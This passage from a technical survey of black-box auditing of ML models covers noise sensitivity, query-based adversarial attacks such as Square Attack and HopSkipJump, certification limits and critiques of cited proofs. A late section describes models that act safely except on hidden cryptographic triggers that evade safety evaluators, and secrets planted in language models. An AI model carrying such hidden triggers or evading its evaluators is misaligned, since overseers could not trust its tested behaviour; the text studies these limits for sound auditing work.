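Another way to estimate noise sensitivity is to break the model into simple parts whose response to noise is already known. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2025) does this for models with yes/no features.

Code each answer as 1 or −1, and "approve" and "decline" likewise. For any set S of features, the parity function χ_S(x) is the product of the answers in S. There are 2^30 such sets for the loan model, and every possible pattern of decisions is a weighted sum of their parity functions:

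h(x) = Σ ĥ(S) · χ_S(x)

The weight ĥ(S), called a Fourier coefficient, is the average of h(x) · χ_S(x) over all profiles. It measures how often the model agrees with that parity function, minus how often it disagrees. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1. (For distributions that don't weight all profiles equally, Ajarra and colleagues use an adjusted set of functions.)

Now flip each answer independently with probability δ, and let ρ = 1 − 2δ. A parity function of one feature survives this noise fairly well, and a parity function of many features doesn't, because any odd number of flips reverses it. The noise sensitivity works out as

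N(h) = ½ · ( 1 − Σ ρ^|S| · ĥ(S)² )

where |S| is the number of features in S. Take δ = 1/30, so that one answer flips on average. A model that approves exactly the homeowners has a single nonzero coefficient, on a set of one feature, and a noise sensitivity of 3.3%. Model B, which goes by whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, has all its weight on the set of thirty, and its noise sensitivity is 44%.

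This formula follows Rubinfeld and Vasilyan. Ajarra and colleagues instead equate the probability of a label change with the sum Σ ρ^|S| · ĥ(S)², which can't be right. If a model approves everyone, its only nonzero coefficient is 1, on the empty set, so the sum is 1 even though the label never changes. The sum measures stability, and an auditor has to convert it into the probability of a label change.

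A billion coefficients are too many to compute, so the auditor uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find the large ones. It starts with all 2^30 sets in one bucket and splits the bucket into sets that contain the first feature and sets that don't. It then estimates the total squared weight of each half from queries, using pairs of profiles that share their answers to the features it hasn't reached yet. It drops any bucket below a threshold and splits the rest by the next feature. Because the squared coefficients add up to 1, at most 100 buckets can have a weight of 0.01 or more at any stage. After thirty splits, each surviving bucket contains a single set. But if a model's weight is spread thinly over thousands of sets, the search may discard nearly all of that weight.

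The main theorem gives a sample size proportional to 1/ε, where plain sampling needs 1/ε², but the proof that Ajarra and colleagues give in the extended version of the paper doesn't establish this. For an error of 0.01, the theorem would reduce the number of samples about a hundredfold, ignoring constants. The proof splits the samples into two groups, multiplies every value in one by every value in the other, and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the products as if they were independent. With 100 samples in each group, the 10,000 products come from only 200 independent draws. The proof also takes the list of large coefficients as given, without counting the queries used to find it.

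The experiments are more encouraging, though hard to interpret. Ajarra and colleagues audited a logistic regression model trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. They used 1,000 samples for the audit and averaged the results over ten runs.

| ρ | Chance that each feature flips | Error of random sampling | Error of the Active Fourier Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 0.033 | 0.016 |
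| 0.30 | 35% | 0.333 | 0.078 |
| 0.35 | 32.5% | 0.299 | 0.139 |

The new method performs best in every comparison, but flipping a third of someone's features is not a small change. The results for random sampling are also suspiciously bad. Even 500 independent pairs should put the estimate within 0.061 of the truth 95% of the time, by Hoeffding's inequality, so chance can't explain an average error of 0.333. The estimate and the "truth" it was compared with may measure different things, perhaps because of the confusion between stability and sensitivity.

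### Monotone models

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that, for models in general, no method can improve on plain sampling by more than a constant factor over a wide range of noise sensitivities. To do better, the auditor has to know something about the model.

Some questions become trivial if the auditor knows that the model is monotone, meaning that changing a 0 to a 1 never turns an approval into a rejection. A lender could code the features so that "yes" always counts in the applicant's favour. To learn whether the model declines everyone, the auditor then only has to query the applicant with thirty "yes" answers, because if she is declined, so is everybody else. Without monotonicity, the auditor would have to check all 1.07 billion profiles.

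Estimating noise sensitivity also takes fewer queries if the model is monotone, though the reduction is smaller. The auditor constructs a path by starting with a random applicant and changing several "yes" answers to "no", one at a time. The decision can change at most once along this path, so the auditor first queries only the two ends. If the decisions match, the decision is the same at every step, so two queries check all eight neighbouring pairs on an eight-step path. If they differ, a binary search finds the step where the decision changes with three more queries.

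Rubinfeld and Vasilyan use such paths by splitting random noise into two phases. The downward phase turns some "yes" answers into "no", and the upward phase then turns some of the original "no" answers into "yes". An approved applicant ends up declined only if she loses her approval in the downward phase and doesn't regain it in the upward phase. The algorithm estimates the probability of each event and multiplies the two probabilities. It then doubles the result, because changes from "decline" to "approve" are as common as the reverse.

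With n features and about one flip on average, the algorithm needs fewer queries than plain sampling by a factor of √n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the loan model, with 30 features, the constants and logarithms outweigh this gain. The factor √30 is about 5.5, but the query count also contains a factor of (log n)^1.5, which is about 6.3. The constants are a bigger problem, because for a 10% relative error the algorithm has to collect over 400,000 successful paths, whereas plain sampling needs about 40,000 pairs if the noise sensitivity is 1%. The result therefore matters more for what is possible with very many features than for auditing this lender.

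Their lower bound shows that any algorithm that estimates the noise sensitivity of monotone functions to within a constant factor needs nearly as many queries as theirs, in terms of n, so a much better one is unlikely. Their algorithm also assumes that the audited model is monotone. An auditor who takes the lender's word for this leaves part of the claim untested.

### Why past decisions can't replace chosen queries

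All these methods let the auditor choose the inputs. An auditor who has only a file of past decisions may find few inputs close enough to compare. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data such an auditor needs for a closely related problem.

Some explanations give a simple rule for how a model behaves in a region around one input, such as "everyone with roughly these answers is declined". The auditor receives random inputs along with the model's decisions and explanations, and tries to estimate how often the explanations are unfaithful to the model. The number of data points needed depends on the locality λ, the smallest share of the data that falls inside any explanation's region. The auditor needs at least roughly 1/λ points. With fewer, every auditing method has at least a one-in-three chance of giving an inaccurate estimate for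 some model and set of explanations. A number of points proportional to 1/λ is also enough, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the desired accuracy.

A claim that a label is constant throughout a neighbourhood has the same form as these explanations, and the lower bound already holds for rules that assign one label to a whole region. The theorem assumes continuous data, so it doesn't apply directly to the loan model, but nearby records are similarly scarce there. If records were spread evenly over all profiles, λ at radius 1 would be one in 35 million.

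The amount of data needed can grow quickly with the number of features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lies on three concentric spheres in d dimensions and the model labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a linear rule on a ball either mislabels at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. In 30 dimensions, that is at most one data point in about 69 trillion.

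They conclude that users who pool their decisions and explanations can't audit such systems in high dimensions, and that an audit requires a third party with more access. For local robustness, being able to choose queries is already a large improvement, because the auditor can test as many points in a neighbourhood as the budget allows.

### What random changes miss

Even when points are placed uniformly at random inside the neighbourhood, few land near its centre if the input has many dimensions. Halving the radius of a ball in d dimensions divides its volume by 2^d, whether distance is measured in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The smaller ball fills a quarter of the larger one in two dimensions, but only about a billionth of it in 30 dimensions.

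Suppose the image classifier mislabels every image in a ball that lies inside an image's neighbourhood and has half the neighbourhood's radius. The ball could touch the original image, so some of the violations could be arbitrarily close to it. In 3,072 dimensions, this ball fills 2^−3072 of the neighbourhood, or about one part in 10^925. A ball with 99% of the neighbourhood's radius would fill only one part in 26 trillion.

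Real violations don't have to form balls, and for continuous inputs the surface area of the boundary between labels is often a better guide to how easily noise will cross it. But if the violations do lie in such a ball, random sampling won't find them. Even a million queries a second since the Big Bang would total fewer than 10^24. In their digit-classifier experiments, Webb and colleagues report probabilities below e^−250, or about 10^−109, as zero, so multilevel splitting with that floor would also give this neighbourhood a violation probability of zero.

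## Searching for a small change that breaks the model

An auditor who uses each answer to choose the next input can often find violations that random changes miss, within a few hundred queries. The auditor takes an image that the classifier labels correctly, fixes a distance measure and a radius, and looks for an image within that radius that receives a different label. Security researchers call this an adversarial attack. Auditors mostly need untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, because any change of label is a violation. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, such as "truck", and usually needs more queries.

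The usual measure of the outcome is accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the model labels correctly and that the attack fails to break. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the model correctly labels every image in the neighbourhood. Attacks can miss violations, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Estimating the gradient from score differences

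An auditor who sees scores can measure how steeply the margin from the previous section changes in any direction by querying two nearby images. The margin is negative until the label changes. If raising one colour value by 0.001 moves the margin from −0.400 to −0.398, the slope for that value is about 2. Measuring all 3,072 slopes this way takes 3,073 queries, and the slopes change as the auditor alters the image.

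Gradient-estimation attacks save queries by changing all the values at once, in random directions. Write M for the margin, x for the current image, u₁ to u_B for the B random directions and σ for a small step. The estimated gradient is

g = (1/B) · Σ [ M(x + σu_b) − M(x) ] / σ · u_b

Each direction counts in proportion to how much it raised the margin. The auditor then moves every value up or down by a small amount α, according to the sign of its entry in g:

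x ← x + α · sign(g)

After each move, the auditor clips the values so that they stay within the radius and between 0 and 1. The attack repeats both steps until the label changes or the budget runs out.

A hundred random directions give a poor estimate of the gradient in 3,072 dimensions. If the margin is roughly linear at this scale, the estimate is typically about 80 degrees from the true gradient, and an estimate at 90 degrees would be useless. With 1,000 directions, the angle is still about 60 degrees. One remedy is to divide the image into tiles and give all the pixels in a tile the same change. Tiles of four by four pixels leave only 192 values to estimate, and a hundred directions then give an estimate within about 54 degrees of the best tiled direction, but the attack can no longer use detail finer than a tile.

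*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) tested Bandits, a tiled attack of this kind, on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. The attack was limited to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, about 13 steps of 1/255, and 10,000 queries per image. Against ResNet-50, a standard image network, Bandits failed on 1.4% of the images. Successful attacks took a mean of 727 queries and a median of 136.

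### Random search with squares

Square Attack, the method that Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced, needs scores but doesn't estimate any slopes. For ℓ∞ changes it works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour up or down by the full radius, at random.
2. Pick a random square in the image. For each colour, set the whole square to the original values plus or minus the full radius, again at random.
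3. Query the new image. Keep the change if the margin has risen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using smaller squares as the search goes on, until the label changes or the budget runs out.

For ImageNet, the first squares covered 5% of the pixels. With the same settings, squares on a 32-by-32 image would start seven pixels wide and shrink to single pixels after 2,000 queries.

The search keeps every pixel value a full radius away from the original, except where this would take it below 0 or above 1. Successful ℓ∞ changes usually lie at these extremes, so the search wastes few queries on smaller changes. Squares work well because image networks apply small square filters, and a compact patch fills more of the areas these filters cover than scattered pixels do. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed scattered pixels with independent signs instead of squares, the average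 number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401.

| Network (ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 0.05) | Bandits: failures | Bandits: average / median queries | Square Attack: failures | Square Attack: average / median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 3.4% | 957 / 218 | 0.3% | 197 / 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 727 / 136 | 0.0% | 73 / 11 |
| VGG-16-BN | 2.0% | 394 / 36 | 0.0% | 31 / 1 |

The median of 1 means that the random stripes alone changed the label of at least half the images.

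These three networks had no defence against attacks. Networks trained on adversarial examples are much harder to break. On one such classifier for handwritten digits, Square Attack lowered accuracy only to 88.25% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, even with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each. The best published attack with full access to the network had reached 88.13%, so the lack of access made little difference on this model.

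### Walking along the boundary with labels

With labels alone, small changes to an image usually bring back the same answer every time, and the auditor can't tell whether the search is making progress. Labels become informative at the boundary between two classes, where a tiny move in one direction changes the label and a tiny move in the opposite direction doesn't. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used this to build an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original:

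1. Mix the original image with random noise until the model mislabels it.
2. Search by repeated halving along the line between the distorted image and the original, and stop just on the wrong side of the boundary. For 3,072 values and ℓ2 distance, this takes about 18 queries.
3. Query 100 slightly displaced copies of the boundary image, and use their labels to estimate which direction leads away from the original label's region.
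4. Jump in that direction. If the new image has the original label, halve the jump until it doesn't. Then return to step 2.

Step 3 uses the formula

v = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄) · u_b

where u_b is a random direction of length 1, φ_b is 1 if the copy displaced in that direction has a wrong label and −1 if it has the original one, and φ̄ is the average of the φ_b. Subtracting the average reduces the error when most copies fall on the same side. In round t, the attack uses 100·√t copies, and for ℓ2 distance the first jump it tries is the current distance from the original divided by √t. A budget of 1,000 queries is enough for about five rounds.

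HopSkipJump looks for the closest mislabelled image it can find, so its results are distances instead of success rates at a fixed radius. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a 20-layer network, its median ℓ2 distance after 1,000 queries was 0.56, compared with 2.78 for Boundary Attack, an earlier label-based method. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump also found ℓ∞ changes of at most 8/255 for around 70% of the images. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach that rate.

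Targeted attacks took more queries. On the same network, the targeted version of HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 2.53 after 1,000 queries and 0.41 after 5,000.

Comparing the two attacks on ResNet-50 gives a rough idea of how many more queries an auditor needs without scores. Using only labels on ImageNet images, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.057 after 1,000 queries, so it had broken half the images within that radius. Square Attack, which uses scores, broke half the images within a slightly smaller radius, 0.05, after 11 queries. The two experiments used different images, and HopSkipJump wasn't aiming for a fixed radius, but those differences can't easily explain a roughly ninetyfold gap in queries.

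### Transfer from a substitute model

An auditor can also attack a model without querying it during the search. The auditor trains or downloads a substitute model for the same task, uses the substitute's gradients to find an adversarial example, and sends that example to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes. Each attempt uses one query, but success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that many published transfer attacks had inflated success rates because they relied on information that a true outsider wouldn't have, such as the target's training data or its number of classes.

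### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

The best-known benchmark for defended image classifiers is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. An auditor with only queries can run just one of these attacks, Square Attack, because the others need the model's gradients. Even so, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that Square Attack beat AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks on all nine digit classifiers in Croce and Hein's evaluation.

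*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison of attacks that work without access to the model's internals. It implements 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks, and reports 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The journal version came out in 2025, but the attacks it covers date from 2017 to 2023.

The best query-based attacks in BlackboxBench also used a substitute model, to predict which changes were worth a query. MCG ranked first among attacks that use the target model's scores, and CISA ranked first among those that use only its labels. Among score-based attacks without a substitute, Square Attack was the best random search, and SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient's entries, was the best gradient estimator. Every attack needed more queries for images far from the decision boundary. Older networks such as ResNet-50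 and VGG-19 were easier to break than newer ones such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16.

*TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark, gives reason to doubt how much substitute models help. It tests attacks that combine several substitutes, in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some with defended targets. Existing methods failed to generalise to the harder settings, and refining the transferred examples with queries brought little or no benefit. This doesn't directly contradict the ranking of MCG and CISA, since TransferBench covers only attacks that start from an ensemble of substitutes. But an auditor who relies on a substitute should also run an attack that works without one.

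Attacks on commercial services may also need more queries than the benchmarks suggest. Some papers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu, 2025) tested attacks directly on cloud services and found them less effective than published results imply. Wu attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers evaluate attacks on local models.

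### A conditional guarantee of success

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, present an attack with a mathematical guarantee that it will find an adversarial example for a black-box model within a fixed number of rounds. The attack works on one image at a time:

1. Query the target on the image and on the 299 most similar images from a sample of 10,000. Train a small substitute to reproduce the answers.
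2. Use the substitute's gradients to find a nearby image that the substitute mislabels. Call it the candidate.
3. Query the target on the candidate. If the target gives the same wrong label, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the candidate and the target's answer to the training set, retrain the substitute, and repeat step 2 in a smaller region around the failed candidate.

The new region's radius is t times the distance between the last two candidates, where t is slightly below 1, so successive candidates get closer together.

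The guarantee requires the substitute to give every training image the same label as the target, with the top score more than 2ε ahead of the next. It also requires a limit γ on how fast the substitute's scores can change. Once two successive candidates are less than ε/γ apart, each score differs between them by less than ε, so the substitute gives both the same label. That label is wrong, because the substitute mislabels the newer candidate. The older candidate is in the training set, where the substitute agrees with the target, so the target mislabels it too.

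If δ is the original radius, the number of rounds this takes is at most about

ln(γδ/ε) / ln(1/t)

In their experiments, Chistyakova and Pautov set t to 0.99 and δ to 0.125. If γ were 10 and ε were 0.1, the guarantee would need about 252 rounds.

The proof also assumes that step 2 succeeds in every round. Suppose the target is robust around the image and labels every candidate correctly. The substitute has to learn those correct labels, and by the same argument it eventually can't mislabel anything in the shrinking region. Step 2 then fails, and the guarantee no longer applies. The assumptions can therefore hold only if the target has an adversarial example, which is what the auditor wanted to find out. Chistyakova and Pautov describe the assumptions as verifiable in practice, and they list weakening this one as future work.

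Chistyakova and Pautov tested the attack on 100 images in each of eight settings, with a limit of 500 queries per image, or 300 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The attack found an adversarial example for every image. In the label-only test of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ distance between its adversarial examples and the original images was 0.061, compared with 0.071 for the closest competitor and 0.082 for HopSkipJump. The largest gap in success rates was on ImageNet with a ViT-B network and access to scores, where Square Attack succeeded on 26% of the images.

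The ImageNet distances are hard to interpret, because several of the averages, such as 0.153, exceed the stated maximum of 0.125. The results also provide little evidence about the guarantee. After the first 300 queries, a budget of 500 leaves 200, and the implementation produces ten candidates per round. If the attack sends all ten to the target, it can run 20 rounds, which guarantee that the distance between candidates shrinks by only about 18%. The attack succeeds long before the proof guarantees that it will, apparently because the substitute predicts the target's behavior well.

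### How many queries any attack would need

Published query counts show how particular attacks performed, but a better attack might need far fewer queries. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) look for a lower bound on the number of queries any attack needs. Their attacker queries a two-class model for labels and must then, without further queries, give a rule for changing every possible input by no more than a given ℓ2 distance. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training data.

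Somebody who knew the model completely could write the best possible rule. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker cause at least half as many errors as that rule, with probability at least 99% over the random choice of training data.

Their lower bound comes from a counting argument. Different training sets produce different models, and any one rule works well only against some of them. Let s be the largest share of the possible models against which a single rule succeeds. An attacker who receives q yes/no answers can end up with at most 2^q different rules, which together succeed against at most a share 2^q · s of the models. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker therefore needs

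q ≥ log₂( (1 − κ) / s )

Głuch and Urbanke describe this bound in terms of the entropy of the decision boundary, meaning how unpredictable the boundary is to someone who knows the training method but not the training data. Because of the logarithm, the bound is large only if the boundary is extremely unpredictable. If the best rule works against only one model in a million, the bound is 20 queries.

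The bound becomes large for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke analyse a simple task in which the two classes lie on parallel line segments in a plane. The classifier's boundary depends on the local arrangement of training points, so an attacker who learns its shape in one place learns almost nothing about its shape elsewhere. To come close to the best possible rule, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. If the classifier instead separated the segments with a straight line, the attacker could approximately locate that line with two binary searches, however large the training set was.

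They also study a small neural network with quadratic activations, trained to tell which of two concentric spheres in d dimensions a point lies on. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid that can be described by about d² numbers, so they expect about d² queries to be enough for an attack. They argue that an attack needs at least about d queries, but prove this only for a simplified model of the network's errors. They suggest that neural networks in general may be much less secure than nearest-neighbour classifiers against attackers who can make only a few queries.

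These bounds apply to an auditor who wants to learn enough about a model to predict its weak points everywhere. Most auditors know less than Głuch and Urbanke's attacker, so they would need at least as many queries to do so. The bounds don't limit Square Attack or HopSkipJump, which can query each image before deciding how to change it.

### The same model at three budgets

The query budget can change a model's reported robustness several-fold. Chen and colleagues measured, at three points in HopSkipJump's search, how far it had to move CIFAR-10 images to change the label given by the same 20-layer network. They also mention that Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute at the time, a rate that helps estimate how long an audit of 1,000 images might take.

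| Queries per image | Median ℓ∞ change found | In steps of 1/255 | Time for 1,000 images at 1,800 queries a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 5.9 | 9 hours |
| 5,000 | 0.008 | 2.0 | 46 hours |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 1.3 | 185 hours |

Chen and colleagues calculate accuracy under attack from these results by multiplying the original accuracy by one minus the success rate. Suppose the network labelled 92% of the test images correctly before the attack. At the median distance the success rate is 50%, so the accuracy under attack is 46%. An auditor with 1,000 queries per image would report 46% at a radius of 0.023, while one with 20,000 would report it at less than a quarter of that radius.

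If all three auditors use a radius of 0.008, the second reports 46%. The medians imply that the first reports more and the third less, but not by how much. If the attack broke 20% of the images after 1,000 queries and 70% after 20,000, the auditors would report 73.6%, 46% and 27.6%. A regulator who required 60% would pass the model on the first report and fail it on the other two. All three figures are valid upper bounds on the same robust accuracy, and the lowest is the most informative.

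The choice of attack can matter even more than the budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran four attacks with an ℓ2 radius of 2.5 and 10,000 queries per image on the adversarially trained digit classifier that had kept 88.25% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| SignHunter | 94.9% |
| SimBA | 75.8% |
| Bandits | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | 2.4% |

An auditor who had tried only SignHunter would have judged this model highly robust. SignHunter did badly because its ℓ2 version searches only the corners of a cube inside the neighbourhood, and this model had few violations at those corners. The model's gradients are also misleading, so an attack that follows the true gradients found more violations when it started from more random points. It left an accuracy of 69.2% with one starting point, 51.3% with ten and 36.0% with a hundred.

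### What an auditor should disclose

Accuracy under attack means little without the distance measure, the radius and the maximum number of queries per image. The auditor should also report the number of restarts, since 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each allow up to a million queries per image. The report should name the software version and settings because two implementations of the same attack can perform differently.

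The stopping rule affects both the accuracy and the query counts. A provider who has to show 60% accuracy could end the attack once accuracy falls close to 60%. Many attacks stop at the first violation, and researchers then average the queries over successful attacks only, which can make a weak attack look efficient. Against Inception v3 with an ℓ2 radius of 5, SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images that SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits all broke, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352. Reporting the success rate at several fixed query budgets avoids this problem.

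The auditor should list every attack tried, including the ones that did badly, and count an image as surviving only if it survived all of them. If one attack breaks 50% of the images and another breaks 40%, together they may have broken between 50% and 90%. Unlike the repeated statistical tests discussed earlier, extra attacks don't create false accusations, because anyone can check each violation by querying the two images again. The only statistical error comes from the choice of images. With 1,000 randomly chosen images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the robust accuracy in the whole population is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured accuracy under attack.

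If the attack used a substitute model, the auditor should report what data trained it and whether they knew anything about the target's training data. They should also report their own computing time. Contract And Conquer, for example, uses only a few hundred queries per image, but it trains the substitute for 100 passes through its data in every round. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) argue that comparisons of attacks should account for this local running time, and found that doing so could substantially raise the success rates of some attacks.

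## Certifying that no small change breaks the model

A neighbourhood may contain a violation even if an attack finds none. A certificate guarantees, under stated assumptions, that the neighbourhood contains no violation. An auditor who assumes nothing about the model can get a certificate only by querying every input in the neighbourhood.

### Why one unqueried input is enough

Suppose the claim is that the lender's decision stays the same for every profile within three changes of an applicant's. Her neighbourhood holds N = 4,526 profiles, including her own. Suppose the safe model scores everyone 0.2, and an auditor passes it after fewer than N queries. Then there is at least one profile in the neighbourhood, z, that the auditor has not queried.

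Now suppose the auditor is given Model A, with z as the one profile that scores 0.9 instead of 0.2. The first query is the same as before, because no answer has come back yet. It isn't z, so the answer is again 0.2. The second query can depend only on the first answer, so it is also the same, as is every later query. The auditor sees the same answers and passes a model that breaks the claim. An auditor who rejects both models is wrong about the safe one. Certainty therefore requires all N queries, however much computing power the auditor has and whether the answers are labels or scores.

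Enumeration can be feasible for the loan model. After querying the model on the applicant's original features, the auditor needs 4,525 more queries to check every change of up to three features, which takes under five seconds at a thousand queries a second. Checking changes of up to ten features takes 53,009,101 queries, or nearly 15 hours at the same rate. For the image classifier, enumeration is infeasible even at the smallest radius.

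Random choice helps only if violations are common. If w of the N inputs violate the claim and the auditor queries B different ones at random, the probability of missing every violation is

C(N − w, B) / C(N, B) ≤ (1 − w/N)^B

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a single violation, this is exactly 1 − B/N, so a 95% chance of finding it takes 95% of the queries that certainty would. The table uses the neighbourhood of up to ten changes.

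| Violating profiles among 53,009,101 | Random queries for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4 million | 14 hours |
| 10 | 13.7 million | 3.8 hours |
| 100 | 1.6 million | 26 minutes |
| 1,000 | 159,000 | 2.6 minutes |

Choosing each input based on earlier answers doesn't improve these odds while every answer looks safe. If each answer so far has been 0.2, the auditor has learned nothing about where to look next and is working through a list they could have written in advance. Any such list of B inputs catches a randomly placed violation with probability B/N. So for every auditor, even one who chooses at random, there is some position where they would catch a lone violation with probability at most B/N. The attacks in the previous section did far better because real classifiers' outputs contain clues that the model in the proof lacks, such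 as a margin that rises on the way to a violation.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, compared partial and exhaustive checks on language models. They planted secrets in models and recorded the response to each of 4,096 prompts per secret. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt produced a leak. Checking only 256 randomly chosen prompts would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of those combinations. Even the exhaustive check was valid only for the way the model was run. Among 48 combinations with fine-tuned models, one verdict changed depending on whether the prompts were run together or one at a time.

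They also prove that certifying that no prompt leaks is co-NP-complete in general, even with a full description of the model, so limited access isn't the only source of difficulty. Given a leaking prompt, anyone can confirm the leak by running the model. But under the standard conjecture that NP and co-NP differ, some leak-free models have no short proof that they are leak-free that a computer could check quickly.

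### The same argument applied to AI safety tests

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, preprint, February 2026) extends the argument to safety testing in general. Srivastava considers a model that behaves like a safe one except on a set of "trigger" inputs, which are rare in testing but may be common in deployment. One example in the preprint is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly.

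Let ε be the share of triggers among test inputs and δ their share in deployment. Let L be the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator makes m queries and estimates the average harm in deployment. Srivastava proves two lower bounds on the expected error in the worst case:

- If the evaluator draws random test inputs, the error is at least (δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m.
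- If the evaluator chooses inputs adaptively, it is at least (εL/4) · (1 − mε).

With ε = 1/10,000, δ = 1/2, L = 1 and 1,000 queries, the first bound is 0.11, a serious error on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second is about 0.00002. The second is so small because the proof scatters the triggers at random over all inputs, which makes them, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. So the second bound doesn't show that an adaptive auditor could overlook a large risk. An auditor who thought of snow could query pictures of it.

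For large risks, Srivastava uses a cryptographic construction. An input is a trigger only if its two halves match under a secret function, and only someone with the key can efficiently find a second half that matches a given first half. The deployment environment has the key and sends only triggers, but an auditor with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of finding one. The construction relies on standard but unproven assumptions, and it fails if the auditor can compute the secret function.

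The adaptive proof mainly uses the hidden-violation argument above. As long as no query hits a trigger, the safe and unsafe models give the same answers, and the chance of a hit is at most mε. With one violation among N inputs, ε is 1/N and the limit is m/N, the same as before. The preprint adds a way to place triggers so that earlier answers don't help, and it converts missed triggers into errors in estimated harm. The other bound uses the same idea, plus the difference between test and deployment inputs.

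Both proofs assume that the two models behave identically on every input that isn't a trigger. Srivastava stresses that these are worst-case constructions and that ordinary trained models needn't behave this way. The adaptive proof also takes for granted that the auditor's queries cover almost none of the inputs that occur in deployment. If only one input ever occurred, one query would be enough. A smaller error is that one theorem gives 2,996 as the number of random queries required for a 95% chance of hitting a one-in-a-thousand trigger, but its proof shows only that this many are enough (2,995 would do). Another proof still contains an abandoned calculation.

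### Assumptions that make certificates possible

The lower bound depends on a model that can fail at one input and nowhere else. If the auditor can rule out such models, a few queries may be enough to determine whether the audited model is robust across a whole neighbourhood.

Suppose the auditor knows that the loan model is monotone, so a "yes" never counts against an applicant. If an approved applicant has fifteen "yes" answers, the worst three changes turn three of them into "no", and there are 455 ways to do that. If the model approves all 455 resulting profiles, it must also approve every other profile within three changes of hers. The auditor therefore needs 455 queries instead of 4,525. For changes of up to ten features, the auditor needs 3,003 queries instead of 53 million.

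In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner call such a list a witness set. For every model in a given class, the labels of these inputs determine whether the model's label changes anywhere in the neighbourhood. They call a class of models certifiable if some algorithm can estimate the robust risk of any model in it to any desired accuracy and confidence. Robust risk counts errors as well as label changes. The algorithm must use a finite number of random inputs and label queries, and these numbers may depend only on the desired accuracy and confidence, so the same budget has to work for every model in the class and every distribution of inputs.

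Linear classifiers in the plane are one certifiable class. They assign one label to each side of a straight line. Under ℓ1 distance, a neighbourhood in the plane is a diamond. If the centre and all four corners have the same label, they lie on the same side of the line, and so does the rest of the diamond. Five queries per input are therefore enough. The same reasoning works in higher dimensions, where the number of queries depends on the number of corners. For a linear two-class image classifier with 3,072 input values, an ℓ1 neighbourhood has 6,144 corners. An ℓ∞ neighbourhood has 2^3,072, and a linear boundary can cut off any one of them alone, so a fixed list of queries would have to include them all.

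With ℓ2 distance, even the linear classifiers in the plane are no longer certifiable. The neighbourhood is now a disc, and a line can cut a thin sliver off its edge at any point. An opponent can therefore answer the auditor's queries without first settling on a line. After any finite number of queries, some line that just cuts the disc and another that just misses it both match every answer so far. Whatever the auditor concludes, the opponent can pick the line that makes the conclusion wrong. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner prove this only for auditors that choose their queries without randomness, and leave randomized auditors to future work.

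A little tolerance in the radius solves this problem. Suppose the auditor must report a label change if there is one within distance 1, must not report one if there is none within 1 + γ, and may give either answer if the nearest change lies in between. The auditor can then query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the circles of radius 1 and 1 + γ. If any corner has a different label, there is a change within 1 + γ. If none does, there is no change within 1. The number of corners needed grows in proportion to 1/√γ, from 8 for γ = 0.1 to 23 for γ = 0.01 and 71 for γ = 0.001.

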